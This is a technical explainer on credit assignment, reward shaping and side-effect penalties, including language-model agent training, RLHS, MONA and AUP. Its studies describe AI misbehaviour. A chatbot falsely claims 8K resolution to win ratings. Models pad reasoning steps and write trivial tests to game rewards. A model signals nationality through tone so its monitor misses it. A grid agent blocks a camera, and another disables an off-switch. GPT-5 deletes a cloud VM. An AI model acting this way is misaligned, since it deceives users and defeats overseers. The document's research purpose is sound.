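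Moral judgements have the same difficulty, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called moral luck. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) argues that someone who fires a gun at an innocent prisoner, without knowing whether it is loaded, bears full responsibility even if the gun is empty. Its measures of responsibility depend on how much a choice raised the probability of harm, whatever happened next. The same standard would suit a learning agent, but the agent has to estimate the probabilities from a record of what happened.

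### Two ways to add up the same corrections

*Temporal-difference learning* keeps an estimate V of the return from each state and corrects it as the agent moves. Each step produces a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the robot's estimates are 8 for the lobby, 7 for the lift door and 9 for the upstairs corridor. The reward is 10 for delivery and 0 for every other step, and γ is 1. Reaching the lift door gives an error of 7 − 8 = −1, reaching the corridor gives 9 − 7 = +2, and delivering the parcel gives 10 − 9 = +1.

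A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how far each error reaches back. An error that arises k steps after the agent leaves a state counts towards that state with weight (γλ)ᵏ. With λ = ½, the corrections are:

| State | From error −1 | From error +2 | From error +1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −1 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Lift door | | +2 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Corridor | | | +1 | +1 |

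The forward view calculates one row at a time. For the lobby, it combines two predictions of the return, 7 after one step and 9 after two, with the actual return of 10 after three. Their weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the weighted average is 8.25, which is 0.25 above the current estimate. The backward view fills in one column at a time. When the error of +2 arises, the agent adds 2 to the lift door's correction and 1 to the lobby's. To do this, it keeps a fading trace of each state it has visited.

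Both views add up the same numbers, because the forward view's target can be rewritten as a sum of errors:

target for sₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The agent then moves each estimate by a small fraction of its total. The two views agree exactly if the agent waits until the end of the trip to update the estimates, but can differ slightly if it updates them along the way.

The backward view is convenient because the agent can process each error as it arrives, but it gives the same credit as the forward view, based only on timing. If the robot picks up the wrong parcel in the lobby, the steps just before the failed delivery get most of the blame. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes time as a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but one that learning can improve on.

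### Credit from Bayes' rule

Their method starts from an outcome and works out how likely it is that the agent took a particular action. Suppose that in another building, a robot picks the lift or the stairs equally often. It arrives on time with probability 0.7 by lift and 0.9 by stairs, so it is on time on 80% of its trips overall. Given that it arrived on time, the probability that it took the lift is

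0.5 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.4375

The lift accounts for 0.4375 of on-time arrivals, which is 0.875 times its usual frequency of 0.5. Multiplying 0.875 by the overall on-time rate of 0.8 gives 0.7, the on-time rate for the lift. The stairs account for the other 0.5625, so their ratio is 0.5625/0.5 = 1.125, and their on-time rate is 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.9.

In general, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)

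Here h is the *hindsight probability*, the chance that the agent took action a in state s given that it later reached s′. The ratio is above 1 if the action made s′ more likely and below 1 if it made s′ less likely. Harutyunyan and colleagues use it to rewrite the action value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σ γᵏ × (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s)) × rₖ]

where k counts the steps after the action, and r(s, a) is its expected immediate reward. The average covers all trips from s, including those that began with a different action. If arriving on time is worth 1, an on-time trip by the stairs therefore adds 0.875 to the running total for the lift. An ordinary average would learn about the lift only from lift trips.

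If the action made no difference to the outcome, the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose the person receiving the parcel gives the robot a bonus on one trip in ten, whether it took the lift or the stairs. The bonus is then no evidence of which route the robot took, so it counts equally towards both and cancels out when the robot compares them. With ordinary averages, a few lucky bonuses on lift trips would make the lift look better than it is.

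The ratio compares an action with the agent's usual behavior. If the robot took the lift on 90% of its trips, its overall on-time rate would be 72%, and the lift's ratio would rise to 0.97, even though the lift would be no more reliable. If the robot always took the lift, the lift's ratio would be 1 for every outcome, and the robot would learn nothing about the stairs.

The agent usually has to learn h as well, by training a network to predict the action from the starting state and a later one. If the description of the later state records which door the robot came through, the network can infer the route, h is always 0 or 1, and the robot again learns from each trip only about the route it took.

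Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the hindsight method on three tiny problems, averaging 100 runs of each. In the first, an agent could walk along a chain of states or jump straight to the end, and the hindsight method switched to the shortcut faster than a standard learner. In the second, the agent's first choice decided the final reward, but the agent had to pass through a stretch of identical-looking states with random rewards before receiving it. The version that conditioned on later states performed best despite this noise. A version that conditioned on the total return did no better than the standard method, because it had to model the noise too. In the third problem, the agent couldn't tell which state it had reached, and only the version based on returns helped.

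### Planning backward from a surprise

An agent with a backward model can also use hindsight while planning. When it learns something new about a state, it corrects the values of states that might have led there. Chelu and colleagues found that this works best where many states lead to a few. In their test, 500 states fed into 50, and those fed into 5, so one discovery near the end could correct many earlier estimates. When the numbers were reversed, each early state had many possible futures. A backward model then needed updates from many of them to get one early value right, whereas a forward model could average over them directly.

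Errors in backward and forward models also have different effects. If a backward model wrongly indicates that the robot could have come from a room that doesn't exist, the agent changes the value of that imaginary room, which does little harm. If a forward model wrongly predicts that a real room leads to an imaginary one, the agent corrupts the value of the real room. In a small navigation task, backward planning was less sensitive to random movements and found the best policy sooner when rewards were random, but even the backward models became too inaccurate when rewards were extremely random.

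Chelu and colleagues found that the best state to plan from depends on whether the agent also learns directly from each move. If it does, it should plan backward from the state it has just left, whose value has just changed, and forward from the state it has just entered. If it learns only by planning, it should plan backward from the state it has just entered and forward from the one it has just left.

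### Crediting the steps of language-model agents

Language-model agents often get one score at the end of a task with dozens of steps. A common training method, *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives every action in an attempt the same credit:

credit = (attempt's score − group average) / group's standard deviation

If four of eight attempts succeed, every action in those four gets +1 and every action in the other four gets −1. This scoring rewards pointless detours in successful attempts and punishes good moves made before a late mistake.

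In 2026, three methods used hindsight to give each step its own credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first, HCAPO. After an attempt, HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and has the same model score each of its earlier actions by how probable that action now is. The model writes no new text, so this takes only about 8% of the training time. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the average for the attempt, multiplies the final reward by that ratio, and uses the product to adjust GRPO's credit. It never lowers the credit of an action in a successful attempt.

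Dividing by the attempt's average is a shortcut, because Bayes' rule requires dividing by the action's probability without the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) object in *RELACE* that an action can score highly in hindsight simply because it was likely all along. Their method scores each action twice, with and without the result in the prompt. Suppose an attempt has two actions. Opening the search page has a probability of 0.9 either way, while choosing an unusual product has a probability of 0.2 without the result and 0.6 with it. HCAPO gives opening the page a weight of 1.2 and choosing the product 0.8. RELACE gives them 0.5 and 1.5, before any limits on extreme weights.

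RELACE then compares the weighted rewards of actions taken from the same state. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 79.4% of tasks with the full method and 75.8% without the second score. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stress that their weights show relevance, not causation. Including a result in the prompt changes how plausible the model rates each action, but that change may not match the action's actual effect.

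Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid having the model score actions in hindsight. They consider tasks that end in success or failure and in which each action leads to one definite next state. If Φ(s) is the agent's chance of eventually succeeding from state s, the hindsight ratio simplifies to

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

If the agent succeeds half the time from a kitchen with the fridge closed and 80% of the time once the fridge is open, opening it multiplies the chance of success by 1.6. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the step's credit, so good moves can earn credit even in failed attempts. To estimate Φ, the chance of success from each state, it combines eight attempts into one map, merges identical states and works back from the outcomes. This resembles backward induction, except that it averages over the actions the agent took instead of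 assuming the agent always takes the best one. When Zhu and colleagues assumed the best action instead, a small model's success rate on the household tasks in ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

The formula would mislead a robot using an unreliable lift. When the robot presses the button, the lift sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, so the ratio from a single trip would make the press look better or worse than it is, depending on luck. Averaging over many presses would remove this error.

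The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares actions taken from the same state by how the attempts that included them ended, without using a hindsight ratio.

| Method and task | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HCAPO, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA, ALFWorld | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
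| GraphHCA, WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| RELACE, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| RELACE, WebShop | 75.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |

The three papers report quite different GRPO results on the same tasks, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable. In every row but the last, GiGPO alone accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. Comparing actions from the same state therefore seems to matter more than hindsight, at least on these tasks. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between its training runs. But a version of HCAPO that shares credit between neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, equal to GraphHCA. Neither later paper includes that version in its main comparison.

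The methods have had some success elsewhere. HCAPO averaged 48.3% on seven question sets that require searching for information, against 47.2% for GiGPO. It also shortened shopping attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. In Sokoban, a small vision-language model succeeded 84.0% of the time with GraphHCA, against 71.1% with GRPO. All these agents are small and trained for their tasks. For comparison, Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that GPT-5.6 Sol, without such training, succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of WebShop tasks.

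### When people judge too early

The agents above learn from a program that checks whether they succeeded. Chatbots often learn from people, who usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that such a rating could reflect:

- *Foresight value* is the benefit people expect, given what they believe after talking to the chatbot.
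- *Hindsight value* is the benefit that a separate world model expects, given what people go on to do. The conversation must not influence this model's picture of the world.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the only model on sale has a 30% chance of being suitable. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot explains this, the customer expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so they don't buy and get 0. If the chatbot instead makes the customer 90% sure that the television is suitable, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys it, although the purchase is still worth −0.4 on average. Training on foresight value rewards the exaggeration, which scores 0.8 while the honest answer scores 0. With hindsight value, the exaggeration scores −0.4, so training rewards the honest answer.

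If cheerful predictions get better ratings, training makes a chatbot produce more of them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. One remedy is to have an overseer approve each step, which "Adding intermediate rewards and side-effect penalties" covers. Liang and colleagues instead delay the rating. In their method, RLHS, a language model simulates what the customer does next and what results, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the simulation.

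Researchers trained small Llama models as chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the evaluator. The chatbot could look up each product's features, but the customer could not. When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, customer satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell, and in the shopping task the benefit ended below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that no product had 8K resolution.

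Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
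| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The hindsight training also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up statements, the chatbot averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

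Simulated hindsight depends on the simulator's accuracy. The chatbot can't raise its rating by misleading the simulator, as long as the simulator doesn't use the conversation to predict the facts. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a brand breaks down, training will teach the chatbot to steer customers away from it. The shopping outcomes were easy to simulate because a product either had the required feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss the effects of decisions that unfold over many stages, such as choosing a career or a medical treatment.

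Judging by outcomes also misses some bad advice. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could talk them out of a good purchase without lowering its score. An evaluator who sees only one outcome may also penalize sound advice that turned out badly by chance. A simulator can reduce that problem by running the same advice many times, which is seldom possible in real life.

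### Responsibility among several agents

When several agents act, a grader also has to decide whose actions to blame. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of backward responsibility for an outcome. A group has *strategic* responsibility if, at some point, its members could have guaranteed a different outcome given what they knew at the time. It has *causal* responsibility if its members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else's strategies and any chance events stayed the same. A group can be a single agent, and in both cases it is responsible only if it has no unnecessary members.

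Suppose two delivery robots approach each other in a corridor. Each picks the north or south side without seeing the other's choice, and they collide if they pick the same side. If both pick north, each robot has causal responsibility on its own, because switching to the south side would have avoided the collision. But neither could have guaranteed this alone, since the other might also have gone south, so only the pair has strategic responsibility.

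Suppose the second robot sees the first one's choice before making its own. The second robot could have been certain of avoiding the collision by going south, so it alone has strategic responsibility. Causal responsibility depends on the second robot's strategy. If it always goes north, the first robot could also have prevented the collision by going south, so each has causal responsibility. If it copies the first robot, the first robot could not have prevented the collision, so only the second has causal responsibility. A record of the collision doesn't show which strategy the second robot followed, so a grader needs to know how it would have acted in other circumstances.

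Strategic responsibility also connects blame with duties set in advance. Baier and colleagues prove that, as long as nobody forgets what they knew or did, a group can guarantee from the start that an outcome never happens if and only if some or all of its members have strategic responsibility for the outcome however it comes about. In the second version of the game, the robot that sees the other's choice can guarantee by itself that they never collide, so a designer could give it the duty of avoiding collisions.

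Luck can make causal and strategic responsibility differ. In another of their examples, ten marksmen can choose to fire at a prisoner, and one rifle holds the only live bullet, but nobody knows which. If the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility. Each of the ten has a tenth of the strategic responsibility, because no smaller group could have been sure of saving the prisoner. Judging by probability also treats the marksmen alike, since each one who fires adds ten percentage points to the chance of death. Training that penalised only the marksman with the live bullet would leave the other nine as ready to fire as before, though they had taken the same risk.

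## Adding intermediate rewards and side-effect penalties

An agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task may rarely get any reward to learn from, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. They also add penalties for damage that the task's own reward does not cover. Either addition can change which behaviour scores best, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend.

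### A bonus for walking toward the charger

Suppose the delivery robot is three steps from its charger. Reaching the charger is worth 10 and ends the task, and γ is 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step toward the charger. Walking straight there gives a return of about 12.8. But the robot could also step forward and back for ever, collecting the bonus on every other step:

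1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy is now to pace up and down and never charge.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving toward a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Game scores can have a similar effect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of trying to finish the game.

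### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a *potential*, Φ(s), which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the charger. Moving from three steps away to two earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and moving back costs 0.97. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

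[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum *telescopes*, meaning that every potential between the first and the last cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The robot's bonuses total 3 whether it walks straight to the charger, where the potential is 0, or paces up and down forever. Each round trip still adds about 0.06 to the bonuses, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that loops earn nothing. But the robot can't gain by looping, because it would get the same total anyway, so only the 10 points for charging separate the two policies.

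This bonus subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which leaves their order unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environments. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but uses the potentials to set its initial action values.

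### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the best policy, and an agent may learn that policy slowly or never. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using a small grid where the agent has to find the one gap in a line of lava. The agent sees only the squares near it, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around the lava. They also tried a naive bonus, which rewards the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away. The table shows results from ten runs of each.

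| Bonus | Average success during training | Success at the end | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

With the naive bonus, the agent looped in almost every episode. The shortest-path potential led it through the gap, but the straight-line potential often led it toward the lava and brought no clear benefit. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

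The deaths come from a rule about how episodes end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only if every final state has a potential of zero. Otherwise the total bonus would depend on where the episode ended. But if the other potentials are negative, any step that ends the episode earns a bonus, even a step into lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. Avoiding lava is still the best policy, since every ending gives the same total bonus and only the goal gives a reward. An agent that has just begun training hasn't learned this yet, so the guarantee doesn't prevent deaths during training.

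Some failures remain unexplained. On an easier map without lava, with a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although all 10 runs without a bonus did. A negative potential gives a small reward even for standing still, and in the failed runs the agent collected more total reward by wandering until time ran out than by reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed the potential so that it penalized standing still, but 2 of 10 runs still failed.

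These bonuses may also change the choices of an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. Over n simulated steps they add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ(s₀) is the same for every candidate, the potential works like the end-point value in "Predicting what each action will lead to". Suppose the charger is just behind a wall and the way round takes twelve steps. A robot that plans three steps ahead will walk up to the wall and stay there if the potential is based on straight-line distance to the charger, but will go round if it is based on the length of the shortest path.

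In robotics, designers mostly use simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly, though their size needed less careful tuning. Designers can also have a language model write the bonuses, as in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), where the bonuses lack the cancelling form. That paper points out that even a one-off bonus for a milestone can change which route an agent prefers, and that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

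### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A language model solves a hard problem in many written steps. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps, usually with a second model trained to estimate whether each step is correct. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to game if the answer checker is trustworthy but don't show which steps helped, while process rewards do show this but rely on a scoring model that can be biased and open to gaming. Process rewards have improved reasoning more than outcome rewards have, particularly in mathematics, but they are harder to build, according to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

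How the step scores are combined matters a great deal. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 1, 1, 0.2 and 1, and the model then pads it with twelve trivial steps that each score 1.

| Combining rule | Four steps | Padded to sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Padding a solution with extra steps improves the sum and average of its step scores without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this happening in training. Its reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward learned to split simple arithmetic into ever smaller pieces. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later.

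Adding up the step scores can do more damage. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed scores learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper's remedy is to use the lowest step score instead, but a missing step doesn't lower that score. An answer that only restates the question correctly could get a perfect score, so the final answer still needs to be checked.

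Another option is to reward each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. Steps that leave the chance unchanged earn nothing, and the rewards add up to the difference between the final and initial estimates. *PGPO* (2026) bases credit on such differences, using potentials that it estimates from groups of attempts. GraphHCA, from the last section, works similarly.

Similar problems occur outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that were rewarded for individual actions and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this,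 but then an agent that fails all its early attempts gets no reward from them. The book suggests always rewarding correct structure and safe behaviour, rewarding progress only when a program confirms it from the state of the page, and rewarding extras such as efficiency only after success. Both sources describe particular training runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Training without looking ahead

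Potential-based shaping preserves the highest-reward policy even when that policy is a reward hack. Suppose an agent can cover a camera now and collect an undeserved reward ten steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with the later reward, and shaping doesn't change that.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the Google DeepMind team developed it for agents whose strategies people may not understand. The two kinds of training favour different actions:

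- ordinary training: the action with the highest r(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: the action with the highest r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer gives approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

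They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the same rewards for both kinds of training.

**Writing tests, then code.** The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were correct. It then wrote a program and earned a second reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to get. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

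**Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with concern, and the monitor didn't detect this. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and was about as high as possible without using nationality.

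**Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no points by itself, so training encourages blocking only if it takes later rewards into account. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it did the task without cheating.

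The protection depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each summary, and the model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. RLHS, from the last section, relies on simulated outcomes, but only to judge a single conversation, and its simulator takes no facts from the chatbot. Using outcomes is riskier when the agent's earlier steps can influence the later evaluation.

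MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or flatter a user who rates each reply. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacks, but they argued that more capable systems might need it.

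*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the team's published data for a neural-network version of the camera task. The agent hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath also tried replacing the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so an agent that had barely learned the task had also had little chance to learn to hack. It is therefore unclear whether MONA stays both safe and useful with a learned overseer.

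### What counts as a side effect

Rewards for progress still leave out anything the designer forgot to mention, such as a vase in the robot's path. Listing every possible kind of damage is impractical, so some researchers use a general penalty for changing the world:

total reward = r(s, a) − β × d(new state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the new state is from a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. "Combining the scores for several objectives" covers the choice of such weights. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that, with a suitable β, the penalty makes an agent walk around a vase, because the detour loses little reward, but still lets it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. They also show how the choice of baseline can create new problems.

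One kind of side-effect penalty compares the current state with the starting state. The agent is penalized for any difference, including changes it didn't cause. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal, but it takes the sushi off the belt on the way, because once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored.

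The **inaction from the start** baseline is how things would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is known as *offsetting*.

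If the rescue earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per step, an agent that keeps the vase safe for twenty steps scores 1 − 2 = −1, while one that puts it back after two steps scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The **stepwise inaction** baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. But putting a vase on the belt looks harmless, because the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such delayed effects, the agent has to simulate doing nothing from then on, both with and without the action, and compare the results.

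The penalty also depends on how distance from the baseline is measured. A simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, but this gives the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder each state has become to reach, averaged over all states. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty is higher.

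### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, each with its own action values Qᵢ. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the new reward are

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

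R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose doing nothing leaves three auxiliary goals with values of 4, 6 and 10, and knocking over a shelf would change them to 4, 3 and 9. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing it by the do-nothing total of 20 gives 0.2. With λ = 0.67, knocking over the shelf lowers the robot's reward by about 0.13.

The penalty counts increases in what the robot can achieve as well as decreases. Suppose people are about to switch the robot off. If it disables the switch, it can achieve far more than it could while off, so a penalty that counted only decreases would not apply.

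Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each with one tempting side effect. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome on each.

| Version | Crate stuck in a corner | Person knocked aside | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet kept from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP with simulation of later steps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
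| AUP, next step only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction-from-the-start baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The relative reachability agent failed tests because it used the inaction-from-the-start baseline and counted only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test if it used AUP's baseline and counted changes the way AUP does.

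The auxiliary rewards in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because many goals depend on the same things, so protecting the agent's ability to pursue random goals often protects the designer's real goal too. The penalty can also stop an agent from finishing its task. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. When λ was above 1, the weighted penalty outweighed the 1 point for finishing the task, so the agent never finished it. The grids were tiny, and the version that passed every test had a perfect model of them.

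### Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents can do damage that is hard to undo. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine in tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is hard to apply to such agents because it needs accurate action values for every auxiliary goal, and the designer has to guess λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty.

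Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change both parts. Several smaller models score each candidate action, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from those for a safe default action. After each step, the method adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η × (harm observed − target rate)

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one step in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm won't exceed the target, provided the default action is harmless and every other action gets some penalty. If none of the overseers can tell a harmful action from the default, raising λ won't prevent that action.

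They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty. The results are for one game, averaged over ten runs.

| Target | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
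| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without lowering the reward, but stricter targets did lower it. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the counts include its mistakes. On software tasks where the agent sometimes had instructions to do harm, the harm rate again stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems. Overman and Bayati caution that controlling an average is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes, and that in practice an agent may not find out promptly, or at all, whether a step did harm.

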